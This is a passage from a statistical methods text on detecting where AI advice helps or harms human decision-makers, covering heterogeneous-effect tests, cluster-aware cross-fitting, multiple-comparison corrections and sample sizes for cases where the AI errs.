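Here β₁ is the average effect, and the controls, such as predicted unassisted accuracy, reduce noise. The coefficient β₂ equals the covariance between the true effect and the prediction, divided by the variance of the prediction. This is the best linear predictor test. A β₂ of 1 means that differences in predicted benefit match differences in true benefit on average, and 0.5 means that they are twice too large. In the latter case the formula pulls the predictions toward the mean, much as shrinkage does. (If π varies between cases, the regression also needs weights of 1 / [π(1 − π)].)

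If β₂ is above zero, the effect varies and the model captures some of the variation. If it is close to zero, either the effect is the same everywhere or the model misses the variation, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. In the school data, Athey and Wager estimated β₂ at 0.32, with a standard error of 0.31.

Sorted-group effects are easier to interpret. The researcher ranks the fresh cases by s, divides them into, say, five equal groups, and subtracts unassisted from assisted accuracy within each. Because advice was assigned at random within every group, each difference is a valid estimate of that group's average effect, even if the ranking is uninformative.

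If these effects differ, the last step is to compare the features of the most and least affected groups, which Chernozhukov and colleagues call classification analysis. This comparison describes the cases the model ranked highest and lowest, so it is useful only after the ranking has passed one of the other checks.

### An invented example with 4,000 decisions

In this made-up example, 100 radiologists each read 40 scans from a pool of 400 and receive advice on a random half of their scans, which gives 4,000 decisions. A model trained on an earlier experiment, with other radiologists and other scans, predicts the benefit of advice for each decision. The researcher sorts the decisions by predicted benefit into five groups of 800. The standard errors account for the same radiologists and scans appearing in more than one decision.

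| Group by predicted benefit | Mean prediction | Unassisted accuracy | Assisted accuracy | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −9 | 84% | 79% | −5 | 3.5 |
| Second | −2 | 81% | 83% | +2 | 3.5 |
| Middle | +2 | 82% | 82% | 0 | 3.5 |
| Fourth | +6 | 78% | 82% | +4 | 3.5 |
| Highest | +13 | 70% | 79% | +9 | 3.5 |

The average effect is +2 points. The highest and lowest groups differ by 14 points. If the group estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²) = 4.9. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.3 to 23.7, so the benefit of advice varies and the model can partly predict where it is larger.

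Advice helps in the highest group, where the interval is 2.1 to 15.9. In the lowest group, the interval is −11.9 to 1.9, which includes zero. The experiment therefore shows that cases in the lowest group gain less from advice than those in the highest, but not that advice harms anyone.

The predictions are too extreme, spanning 22 points from the lowest group to the highest, while the estimates span 14. A line through the five groups has a slope of 0.59 (standard error 0.21), which approximates β₂. A scan with a predicted benefit of 13 points is 11 above the average prediction, so a better estimate of the benefit for scans like it is 2 + 0.59 × 11 = 8.5 points.

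A test that all five effects are equal is less conclusive. The squared distances from the average add up to 106, and dividing by 3.5² gives 8.7, for a p-value of 0.07. This test covers differences of any kind among the groups, so it is less sensitive than the slope to the particular pattern the model predicted. The researcher should say beforehand which test counts. The second and middle groups are in the wrong order, but by only 2 points with a standard error of 4.9, which is no evidence against the ranking.

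Classification analysis might then show that the AI was more than 90% confident on 62% of decisions in the highest group but only 18% in the lowest, and that the older machine took 9% of the scans in the highest group and 41% in the lowest. This would suggest groups to name in the next experiment, but it would not show what causes the difference.

### Training and testing on the same experiment

Few researchers have an earlier experiment to train on. With only the 4,000 decisions, they could train on half and test on the other half. Each group's standard error would then rise from 3.5 to about 4.9. The 14-point difference would have a standard error of 7 and would barely be significant, even if a model trained on so little data ranked the cases equally well. The result would also depend on how the decisions happened to be split.

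Chernozhukov and colleagues deal with the arbitrary split by repeating it many times and reporting the median estimate. Their interval runs from the median of the lower limits to the median of the upper limits. If the intervals in each split are calculated at 95%, the combined interval counts only as a 90% interval. They similarly double the median p-value.

Imai and Li (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, divide the data only once, into several folds. The researcher trains a model on all folds but one, sorts and compares the cases in the remaining fold, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. The estimate for each group is the average over folds. Every decision contributes to testing, and the variance formula accounts for both the random division and the gain from using every fold.

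They provide one test of whether all group effects are equal and another of whether the true effects rise in the order the model predicted. Their variance formula is exact for samples of any size. The tests rely on large samples, although they did reasonably well in small simulated ones. The estimates describe the algorithm's average performance over possible training sets, not the performance of the one ranking an organisation would use.

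*Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"* (Imai and Li, 2025) compared Imai and Li's own method with 250 repeated splits in simulated experiments with 100, 500 and 2,500 units. Repeated splitting took about 40 times as much computation. Its 95% intervals contained the true value almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. This disadvantage largely disappeared in the biggest samples when the repeated-split method also used predictions of baseline outcomes, as its inventors intended. Neither method gave false confidence in these simulations, so the choice depends mostly on computing time and the width of the intervals.

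Calculating a test statistic in each of five folds and combining the results as if they were independent gives false confidence. They are not independent, because each fold helps to train the models that the others test. Wager (2024), in *Sequential Validation of Treatment Heterogeneity*, measured the effect of this mistake in simulated trials of 1,000 people, using causal forests and a 5% significance level.

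| How the five folds are combined | False alarms when the effect is constant | Detections when the effect varies |
|---|---|---|
| As if independent | 9.7% | 83% |
| Median p-value | 0.2% | 21% |
| In sequence | 5.2% | 66% |

The sequential method trains on fold 1 and tests on fold 2, then trains on folds 1 and 2 and tests on fold 3, and so on. Because each model trains only on folds earlier than its test fold, the researcher can add up the results. The median did badly here partly because each p-value came from only 200 people, whereas Chernozhukov and colleagues intended it for splits into roughly equal halves.

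### Rank-weighted effects

The number of groups is arbitrary, and cutting the cases into four or ten instead of five can change the picture. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, avoid the choice. For any share u of cases at the top of the ranking, they calculate

TOC(u) = average effect in the top u − average effect in all cases.

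TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. A worthless ranking gives a curve that stays at zero. The invented example gives the following points.

| Top share of cases | Average effect there | TOC | Share × TOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| 40% | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

A rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, is a weighted average of this curve. Weighting all shares equally gives the AUTOC, the area under the curve. These five points give an AUTOC of about 3.1, with a standard error of 1.2, so a zero value is unlikely. Weighting each point by its share gives the Qini coefficient, here about 1.2. A full calculation uses every case's rank instead of five groups.

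The last column shows how much more overall accuracy would rise if advice were shown on the top-ranked cases instead of on the same share of cases chosen at random. Showing advice on only the top 40% would raise accuracy by 0.4 × 6.5 = 2.6 points, while showing it on a random 40% would raise it by 0.8, a difference of 1.8. The AUTOC puts most weight on the top of the ranking, so it suits a search for a few cases with large gains. The Qini coefficient treats the top and bottom of the ranking symmetrically, so it is suitable when finding the cases that advice harms is as important as finding those it helps.

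A RATE uses only the order of the cases, so it can compare rankings from any source. A researcher could rank scans by a causal forest's estimates, by the AI's stated confidence, and by how often people misread such scans without assistance, then test all three rankings on the same data. A simple ranking that does as well as the forest is preferable because it is easier to explain and maintain. The test data must not have been used to build any of the rankings, because the method treats each ranking as fixed.

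Yadlowsky and colleagues applied RATEs to two blood-pressure trials and found no significant evidence that the treatment effect varied with the rankings. In a large marketing trial, they found robust evidence that it did for some of the advertising campaigns.

### Holding out whole people and whole scans

Li, Harhay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* that most of these methods assume independent observations. But decisions in an AI experiment come from a limited number of people and cases, so splitting the decisions at random puts the same people and cases on both sides.

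In the school data, when Athey and Wager ignored which school each student attended, the variance of the fitted effects grew by a factor of 5.8 and the test for varying effects became clearly significant. They then trained the same kind of forest on four-fifths of the schools and tested it on students from the rest. This test found almost no evidence of varying effects, with a t-statistic of 0.058. The forest had fitted how well the lessons happened to work in particular schools, which doesn't help predict the effect in a new one.

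In an AI experiment, cases can be grouped by radiologist, as students are grouped by school. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, randomised access to an assistant by agent but measured outcomes for each chat. If an analyst split the chats at random into training and test data, a flexible model could identify an agent from features such as experience and past ratings, and reproduce that agent's results in the test data.

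The same can happen with a scan. An AI probability of 81.37% practically identifies the image, because no other scan in the pool is likely to have that exact value. If the AI's advice happened to mislead several readers of that scan in the training data, the model will predict harm for the scan's next reader, and will be right for reasons that do not carry over to new scans.

Standard software for causal forests can hold out whole clusters of decisions, grouped either by person or by scan but not by both. To hold out both, a researcher can divide the people into five sets and the scans into five sets, which sorts the decisions into 25 blocks. Predictions for each block come from a model trained on the 16 blocks that share none of its people or scans. In the invented example with 4,000 decisions, this leaves about 2,560 for training each model, compared with 3,200 in ordinary five-fold cross-fitting.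 The standard errors in the checks must also account for repeated people and repeated scans.

Which data to hold out depends on where the organisation will use the ranking. A hospital that wants to predict the benefit for its current radiologists on future scans needs to hold out scans but not radiologists, and it may use each radiologist's record as a feature. A developer who plans to sell the system to other hospitals needs to hold out both scans and radiologists, and perhaps whole hospitals.

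### Which features the search may use

A feature is safe to use in the search if showing or hiding the advice could not have changed it. The AI's answer and confidence qualify if the system produces them before the person starts and logs them in both arms. The person's experience and their accuracy in an earlier unassisted session also qualify.

What the person does after seeing the advice does not qualify as an input to the search. Suppose half of the scans are easy, with 90% accuracy, and half are hard, with 60%. Advice changes neither figure and only makes people faster on the easy scans. Without advice, people spend over a minute on every scan, so their accuracy on scans that take over a minute is 75%. With advice, only the hard scans take that long, so the figure is 60%. A search that includes reading time would wrongly show that advice lowers accuracy by 15 points on scans that take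 over a minute.

Grouping people by whether they accepted a suggestion, opened the explanation or used the assistant at all creates the same problem. One reason, given in *Generative AI in Action*, is that agents with higher customer ratings may be less likely to use the assistant. Users and non-users would then differ even if the assistant had no effect.

### Applications to AI assistance so far

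Few experiments on AI assistance from 2025 and 2026 appear to have used these methods. *The As-If Machine* (2026) is one that did. It tested whether personalised AI counterfactuals make distant policy risks feel closer, so it measured how people felt about the risks, not whether they decided correctly. The causal-forest analysis for the comparison with a placebo on the topic of science funding included 644 participants and more than a dozen features. The paper reports how the estimated effect changes with each feature when the others are held fixed.

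For attitudes toward AI, the coefficient on one outcome was 0.09 per standard deviation, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.26. For the share of words that came from the AI, it was 0.01 (−0.19 to 0.20). Neither estimate is evidence of a difference, but both intervals include moderate differences. The features also included how often participants accepted the AI's suggestions. The placebo group also had an acceptance rate, but the kind of suggestion a person received could have changed it, so a coefficient on this feature would be hard to interpret.

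Small samples may explain why there are so few applications. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) randomised physicians to three forms of advice on treating sepsis, and hid the advice on one of the four to six cases each physician saw. This produced 225 unaided decisions, of which 47.1% were optimal. Dividing them into five sorted groups would leave 45 per group. Even if the decisions were independent, unaided accuracy in each group would have a standard error of 7.4 percentage points, and comparing it with assisted accuracy would add more uncertainty.

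The public chest X-ray data from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues are more promising for a search. But a model looking for the kinds of patient for whom AI advice does harm would have only 324 patients to learn from, no matter how many radiologists read each case.

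## Correcting for many comparisons

An analyst with only 324 patients can group them in hundreds of ways, and some groupings will show a large effect by chance. Suppose advice has no effect in any of 20 unrelated groups, and the analyst tests each group at the usual 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing no effect, so the chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The analyst therefore has a 64% chance of getting at least one false positive.

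A study of AI assistance can easily involve more than 20 tests. Five types of case, four groups of decision-makers, AI-right and AI-wrong cases, and three outcome measures give 5 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 120 separate effects. If the advice made no difference, an average of 120 × 0.05 = 6 effects would be significant at the 0.05 level. Overlap between tests, such as when accuracy and probability error come from the same readings, doesn't change that average. It does make false positives cluster, so some studies have none and others a dozen.

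### Two error rates

A correction applies to a family, meaning the set of tests that the researcher treats together. If V is the number of false findings in the family and R the number of findings in all, then

family-wise error rate = P(V ≥ 1)

false discovery rate = E[V / R], counting V / R as zero when there are no findings.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding, while the false discovery rate is the expected share of findings that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, point out that the two are equal when no effect is real, because every finding is then false. When some effects are real, the false discovery rate is usually lower. For example, a list of 19 true findings and one false one counts as a family-wise error, but only 5% of its findings are false.

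Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when a single false finding would make the conclusion wrong. If a hospital wrongly announces that AI advice harms decisions on children's scans, the error matters even if the other 19 findings in the analysis are sound. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a screen that picks groups for the next experiment, where one false finding in twenty wastes little effort.

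Benjamini and Hochberg also recommend controlling the false discovery rate when researchers make a separate recommendation for each subgroup, since some mistakes are tolerable. This is reasonable if the mistakes are about equally serious. But the rate applies to the whole list and may not hold for an item picked from it. If 19 findings are unsurprising benefits and the twentieth is an unexpected harm, a 5% rate for the list is little guide to whether the harm is real.

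### Holm's method and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The simplest way to control the family-wise error rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, m. Holm's method gives every finding that Bonferroni does and sometimes more. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / m, the next with 0.05 / (m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Every result before that point counts as a finding. Holm's method controls the error rate however the tests are related.

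The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It compares the i-th smallest of m p-values with the threshold 0.05 × i / m and finds the largest i for which the p-value is at or below that threshold. That result and all those with smaller p-values count as findings, even if some missed their own thresholds. The original proof assumes independent tests, but later proofs cover many kinds of positive correlation.

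Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate the difference with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial compared the treatments on 15 kinds of event that could follow treatment. The five smallest p-values were as follows.

| Rank | P-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 |
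| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 |
| 4 (deaths in hospital) | 0.0095 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 |

Holm's method stops after three findings. Benjamini–Hochberg gives four, including the reduction in deaths.

### A radiologist's experience with AI and one finding out of 15

For each of 15 chest findings, Yu and colleagues tested whether radiologists who had used AI tools before gained more or less from the AI than those who had not. The two groups differed for edema (fluid in the lungs), with p = 0.009, which would be fairly strong evidence if edema were the only finding tested.

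But with 15 independent tests and no real differences, the smallest p-value would be 0.009 or lower about 13% of the time. Researchers often report an adjusted p-value, the lowest error rate at which a result would still count as a finding. For the smallest of 15 p-values, Holm's method gives 15 × 0.009 = 0.135. Benjamini–Hochberg gives the same figure unless many of the other p-values were just above 0.05. Yu and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg and reported only that the adjusted value was above 0.05.

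The figure of 0.135 also depends on treating the 15 findings as the family. Yu and colleagues tested their other two predictors in the same way, and in a family of all 45 tests, Holm's adjusted value would be 0.405. They then repeated the tests with AUROC, which makes up to 90. Chance alone would put about 4.5 of these below 0.05, and only two were, the edema result and a link between AI experience and airspace opacity (p = 0.045). Edema is one kind of airspace opacity, so the two results may be related, but they may also share the same noise. Prior use of AI tools may still matter for edema, but these data give a hospital little reason to act on it.

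Other experiments on human–AI work have also had to decide which tests to correct together. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) tested 25 combinations of human and AI personality traits for each outcome. It applied Benjamini–Hochberg within groups of related outcomes, such as ad quality and teamwork, because it aimed to describe a pattern of effects rather than avoid even one false positive. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg as the main correction and Holm as a stricter check, with one family of eight outcomes and two families of three. Smaller families mean milder corrections, so researchers should define the families before they see the data.

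### Using the correlation between tests

Holm's method is stricter than necessary when strata overlap. If advice has no effect, and outcomes are similar across strata, the correlation between the test statistics of two strata is roughly

cases in both / √(cases in one × cases in the other).

Suppose the older machine took 400 scans, 100 of them in the emergency department. The correlation between the result for all 400 and the result for those 100 is 100 / √(400 × 100) = 0.5. A lucky run of cases tends to affect both results, so the two tests are less likely to produce at least one false finding than two unrelated tests would be.

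Resampling methods take this into account. The researcher leaves every decision as it was, reassigns the labels "assisted" and "unassisted" at random in the way the experiment did, recalculates the statistic for every stratum and records the largest. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large the biggest statistic gets by chance. A stratum counts as a finding if its real statistic exceeds 95% of these maxima. The researcher can then remove that stratum and repeat the comparison with the remaining ones, much as in Holm's method.

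Wang (2026), in *ATHOS*, applied this idea to an HIV trial with 221 overlapping subgroups. Holm's method initially requires a subgroup's effect to be 3.69 standard errors above zero. Allowing for the overlap lowers this to 3.48, the threshold for about 100 independent tests. In one comparison of treatments, Wang's procedure confirmed a benefit in 73 subgroups, compared with 62 for Holm's method.

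Reassigning the labels assumes that the AI's advice changed nothing, which is false in a stratum where gains and losses cancel out to an average effect of zero. If the arms are also unequal in size, the threshold can be too low. In one of Wang's examples, with 50 subgroups and three treated people for every untreated one, the family-wise error rate was 6.4% instead of the intended 2.5%.

A bootstrap keeps the real assignment and simulates the noise in the outcomes. It targets average effects but needs large samples. In simulations with 200 patients, 1,497 subgroups and no treatment effect, the bootstrap alone produced false claims in 40% of trials. Wang therefore confirms a subgroup only if both methods do, which cut the rate to 2.6%. In large, evenly split trials, requiring both barely reduces sensitivity. Wang's bootstrap treats participants as independent, so a researcher would have to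 adapt it for experiments in which the same radiologists and scans recur.

### Why correction can hide harm

All these corrections make it harder to claim an effect, including a harmful one. Suppose advice lowers accuracy by 10 points in one of 20 strata, and the standard error in each stratum is 3.5 points. An uncorrected test detects the harm 82% of the time, but a test at Holm's first threshold of 0.05 / 20 detects it only 43% of the time. A developer who tests many strata and applies a strict correction can therefore keep real harm from showing up as significant without doing anything improper.

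In its published statistical guidance for clinical trials, the FDA, the US medicines regulator, accepts corrections in safety tests but warns that missing a real harm is usually the greater concern. It prefers confidence intervals to tests for assessing safety. In *Regulatory issues with multiplicity*, a presentation on European guidance, Benda (2017) calls adjustment counterproductive when the tests are used to flag possible risks.

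A confidence interval shows how much harm remains possible when a result is not significant. If the estimated effect in a stratum is −6 points with a standard error of 3.5, the result is not significant even without correction (p = 0.09). But the 95% interval runs from −12.9 to 0.9, so the advice could be doing serious harm. Someone who wants to claim that advice is safe in that stratum should set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 3 points, and show that the whole interval lies above −3. With this standard error, the estimate would have to be at least +3.9.

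This reverses the burden of proof and changes when correction is needed. A hospital that claims advice is safe in all 20 strata needs every stratum to pass, so it doesn't need a correction. If it plans to use the AI in whichever strata pass, each stratum is another chance to approve a harmful use, and a correction is appropriate.

False subgroup claims can also do harm by leading people to withhold something useful. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, recall an early trial in which aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women. Many physicians withheld aspirin from women for years, until later studies failed to reproduce the difference. So when an apparent harm in a stratum is no longer statistically significant after correction, that is a reason to monitor the stratum and collect more data,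 but not always to switch off the advice there.

### Running fewer tests

A joint test checks whether the effect is the same in all strata, so one test replaces many comparisons. Yu and colleagues examined whether the benefit of the AI varied across five ranges of AI error. Comparing every pair of ranges for 15 findings would have taken 150 tests. They instead ran one joint test per finding, and ten of the 15 tests remained significant after correction.

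Some researchers use the joint test as a gate and run separate tests only if it is significant. This limits false findings well when all the effects are equal, but a single real difference can make the joint test significant. If one of ten strata has a large effect and the other nine have none, uncorrected tests on those nine will give at least one false finding 37% of the time, assuming they are independent. The separate tests therefore still need correcting. Like the test of five sorted groups in the invented example, a joint test spreads its sensitivity over every possible pattern, so it can miss harm confined to one stratum. This makes it a poor gate for safety checks.

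The usual formulas for joint tests may be too lenient as well. Young (2018) reanalysed 53 experimental papers from economics journals by reassigning the treatments at random. Joint tests done this way gave 33 to 49% fewer significant results than conventional joint tests did.

### Naming strata and cut-offs in advance

Readers can judge a correction only if they know how many tests the researcher ran. Pre-registration, a dated public plan written before the data are available, provides that number. For an assistance study, the plan should list the strata, the outcome measure, the expected direction of each difference, the family of tests and the correction. It should also separate the few confirmatory tests from the exploratory ones. *Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* does this in a table that marks each analysis as preregistered or exploratory. Researchers still need the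 correction when they name groups in advance, because a plan with 120 strata still leads to 120 tests.

The plan needs exact cut-offs too. "Experienced radiologists" could mean more than two, six or ten years, and "low AI confidence" could mean below 60% or below 90%. Suppose a researcher tries two cut-offs, one separating the least experienced third of radiologists from the rest and the other separating the most experienced third, and reports whichever gives the smaller p-value. The chance of a false finding rises from 5% to about 9%, and trying more cut-offs raises it further. Readers who see only the reported split cannot correct for this.

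Schandelmaier and colleagues describe a breast-cancer trial whose investigators openly searched for the cut-off on a genetic score that gave the largest difference between groups. Even with that cut-off, the interaction had a p-value of 0.17. Treating years of experience or AI confidence as a continuous variable avoids having to choose a cut-off, though the researcher should still specify the shape of the relationship beforehand.

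### Testing candidates on new data

Researchers who plan to collect new data can explore the original data freely, then correct only for the hypotheses they test in the new data. Suppose a search through 120 strata suggests three where advice does harm. If a new experiment tests only those three, Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 3 = 0.017. If all 120 strata were tested in the original data, the threshold for the smallest p-value would be 0.0004.

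Splitting a single experiment gains much less. A p-value of 0.0004 requires an effect of about 3.5 standard errors, and a p-value of 0.017 requires about 2.4. But halving the data raises the standard error by 41%, so an effect of 2.4 standard errors in half the data equals about 3.4 in the full data. The split is still useful when the researcher could not have named the strata beforehand, but estimates from the exploratory half tend to be exaggerated.

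Replication can reverse a finding. Schandelmaier and colleagues cite a trial of surgery on narrowed neck arteries in which investigators tested more than 20 patient characteristics without correction. Surgery seemed less beneficial for patients on low-dose aspirin, but the results of a later trial that randomly assigned the aspirin dose pointed in the opposite direction.

A researcher could test the edema result in a similar way. The chest X-ray experiment included 87 radiologists whom Yu and colleagues did not analyse. If those radiologists answered the same question about previous use of AI, the researcher could test this one prediction on them without any correction. The patients would be the same 324, so the test would show whether the result extends to other radiologists, but not whether it extends to other scans.

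### Criteria for judging a subgroup claim

Schandelmaier and colleagues created ICEMAN, an instrument with five questions about a subgroup claim from a randomised trial. They designed it for differences between patients, but the questions also fit differences between radiologists.

| Question | Answer for the edema result |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction? | Unclear: they treated AI experience as a sign of skill with AI, with no specific prediction for edema |
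| Does earlier evidence support the difference? | Little: they call the trait understudied |
| Does an interaction test make chance unlikely? | Partly: p = 0.009, where the best rating requires 0.005 or less |
| Did they test three or fewer predictors, or correct for the number? | They corrected, and the result did not survive |
| Did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs on a continuous trait? | Not applicable: the trait is yes or no |

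Two answers that probably reduce credibility usually limit the overall rating to "moderate", but here the failed correction would justify "low", which corresponds to 25 to 50% confidence that the difference is real. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* examined 379 cancer trials with subgroup analyses and rated most claims of a difference as low or very low in credibility on these questions.

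Some medical criteria for judging subgroup results do not work well for AI assistance. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* proposes that guideline writers normally ignore a subgroup result unless the trial showed a meaningful benefit overall. This stops a company from promoting a failed drug by finding a group in which it appeared to work. But researchers who applied the rule to AI advice would dismiss evidence that the advice helps in some cases and harms in others whenever the gains and losses cancel out in the average.

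For claims of low credibility, ICEMAN recommends using the overall estimate for every group. This is a sensible default for a claimed benefit, but for a suspected harm it could mean continuing to show advice in a group where the best estimate is that advice lowers accuracy. The decision should therefore take into account the consequences of being wrong as well as the credibility rating.

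## How much data rare cases require

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, so the harm those mistakes do is harder to measure. In a trial with 1,000 assisted decisions, an AI with 80% accuracy is wrong in about 200 cases, and an AI with 99% accuracy is wrong in about 10.

### How many AI-wrong decisions a trial needs

Suppose people get 80% of the AI-wrong cases right on their own, and a researcher wants to detect a fall to 65% when they see the AI's advice. With p₀ for unassisted and p₁ for assisted accuracy, the usual formula for the number of decisions in each arm is

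n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Here n = 7.84 × 0.3875 / 0.0225 = 135.

Those are 135 AI-wrong decisions. The total number of decisions depends on how often the AI errs.

| AI's error rate | Decisions per arm to detect a fall from 80% to 65% | Decisions per arm to detect a fall from 80% to 72.5% |
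|---|---|---|
| 20% | 675 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1,350 | 5,000 |
| 5% | 2,700 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 13,500 | 50,000 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, these cases also affect the average less. A 15-point loss on 1% of cases lowers overall accuracy by only 0.15 points, so a hospital that cares only about its average can accept a rough estimate of the loss. It needs a more precise estimate if missing the AI's mistakes is especially harmful, or if the AI may err more often on new patients.

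A study needs fewer scans if each one is read both with and without AI advice. According to 2022 training slides from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), this design multiplies the variance by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two results on the same patient. With r = 0.5, about 68 scans that the AI gets wrong would be enough.

### Many readers, few wrong scans

The formula assumes independent decisions. When decisions come in clusters, such as several by one physician or several about one scan, researchers multiply the required number by the design effect,

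1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of decisions in each cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike they are. The sepsis experiment described in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* set its target of 250 participants after considering values of ρ from 0.1 to 0.4. If ρ describes decisions by the same physician, the design effect for four decisions is between 1.3 and 2.2. The four then carry as much information as two or three independent ones.

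Each additional rater of the same items reduces variance by less than the one before. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) checked an AI judge's verdicts against two human raters and assumed a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between them. With k raters, the variance is (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k times the variance with one. A second rater therefore reduces it to 75%, and ten raters would reduce it to 55%, but no number of raters could bring it below 50%. The study's 480 items covered only ten medical questions, with 48 items each. Even a correlation of 0.1 between items on the same question would make the 480 items only as informative as about 84 independent ones.

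The same limit applies to scans the AI gets wrong, because more readers cannot even out the variation in the effect of advice between scans. Suppose that variation again has a standard deviation of 20 points, and the same scans appear in both arms. With K wrong scans and m readings of each per arm, and ignoring differences between readers, the variance of the estimated effect in squared percentage points is roughly

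20² / K + 3,875 / (K × m),

where 3,875 is the 0.3875 from the sample-size formula, converted to percentage points. Adding readers shrinks only the second term. The table shows the power to detect a 15-point fall.

| Readings of each wrong scan, per arm | 10 wrong scans | 40 wrong scans |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | 39% | 92% |
| 20 | 49% | 97% |
| 100 | 62% | over 99% |
| Unlimited | 66% | over 99% |

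With 200 readings per arm, a study has 49% power if 10 scans are each read 20 times, and 79% if 40 scans are each read 5 times. If the AI is wrong on only 10 scans, power stays below 80% no matter how many radiologists read them.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that many designs have such a ceiling. They recommend giving people different cases where possible. If 30 people all judge the same 15 cases, the study covers 15 cases, but if each person gets a separate set of 15, it covers 450. If 450 cases are too many to find, the 30 people can be split into three groups of ten, and each group can judge a different set of 15, which covers 45 cases.

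A study can also have too few readers, and adding cases may not make up for it. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used data from five radiologists comparing two kinds of heart-vessel scan to plan a larger study. To detect a difference of 0.05 in AUROC with 80% power, the study would need 170 cases with six readers or 213 with five, but with three readers even 2,000 cases would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers if the results are meant to apply to other readers.

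Many studies are close to that minimum. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found between 2 and 18 readers per data set, with a median of 5.5. Even a study with enough readers and cases to estimate the average effect may provide little information about the AI's mistakes. An AI with an error rate of 5% gets only about 11 of 213 scans wrong.

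### The cost of comparing strata

Comparing two strata takes more data than estimating the average effect. Suppose a stratum contains a share q of all decisions, and let V be the variance of the average effect. If decisions are equally noisy everywhere, the effect in the stratum has variance V / q, because it rests on only that share of the data. The effect in the rest has variance V / (1 − q). The variance of the difference is the sum of the two:

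V / q + V / (1 − q) = V / [q(1 − q)].

| Stratum's share of decisions | Variance of the difference, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times |
| 20% | 6 times |
| 5% | 21 times |
| 1% | 101 times |

Researchers need 4 times as much data to estimate the difference in effect between two equal halves of the cases as precisely as the average effect. If the difference is smaller than the average effect, they need even more data to detect it, because halving an effect quadruples the required sample. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) combines the two factors. If advice adds 15 points in one half of the cases and 25 in the other, the average effect is 20 and the difference is 10, so detecting the difference takes 4 × 4 = 16 times the sample. Comparing a stratum that contains 5% of the decisions with the rest takes 21 × 4 = 84 times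 the sample if the difference is again half the average effect.

The factor of 16 assumes that the difference is half the average effect. With effects of 10 and 30 points, the factor is 4, and with effects of 0 and 40 it is 1. When gains and losses nearly cancel, the average is harder to detect than the difference. In the hospital example, advice added 4 points when the AI was right and subtracted 16 when it was wrong, so the average effect was 2 points and the difference was 20. Detecting the average takes about 6,000 decisions per arm, while detecting the difference takes about 930, even though the AI was wrong in 10% of cases.

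The rule of 16 is a better guide for features that an assistance rule could use, such as a radiologist's experience, where effects often differ in size but not direction. In an example from Data Colada, a blog on research methods, if a study in one group had 100 participants, a new study would need 800 to show that the effect is 70% smaller under another condition.

For more complicated comparisons, researchers can simulate the experiment many times with an assumed effect and count how often the analysis detects it. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) used simulation to plan a test of whether the effect of AI support depended on both the correct label and the model's accuracy. The test needed 340 participants across four conditions for 82% power to detect a small effect of this kind.

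Its second study had to recruit 551 people because it excluded 209. Of the 196 who failed an attention check, 130 were in the group without AI support, possibly because they were not used to reading text on the screen. Such uneven exclusions shrink the sample and can also bias the comparison. If a study excludes careless people from only one arm, those who remain there are more careful than people in the other arm.

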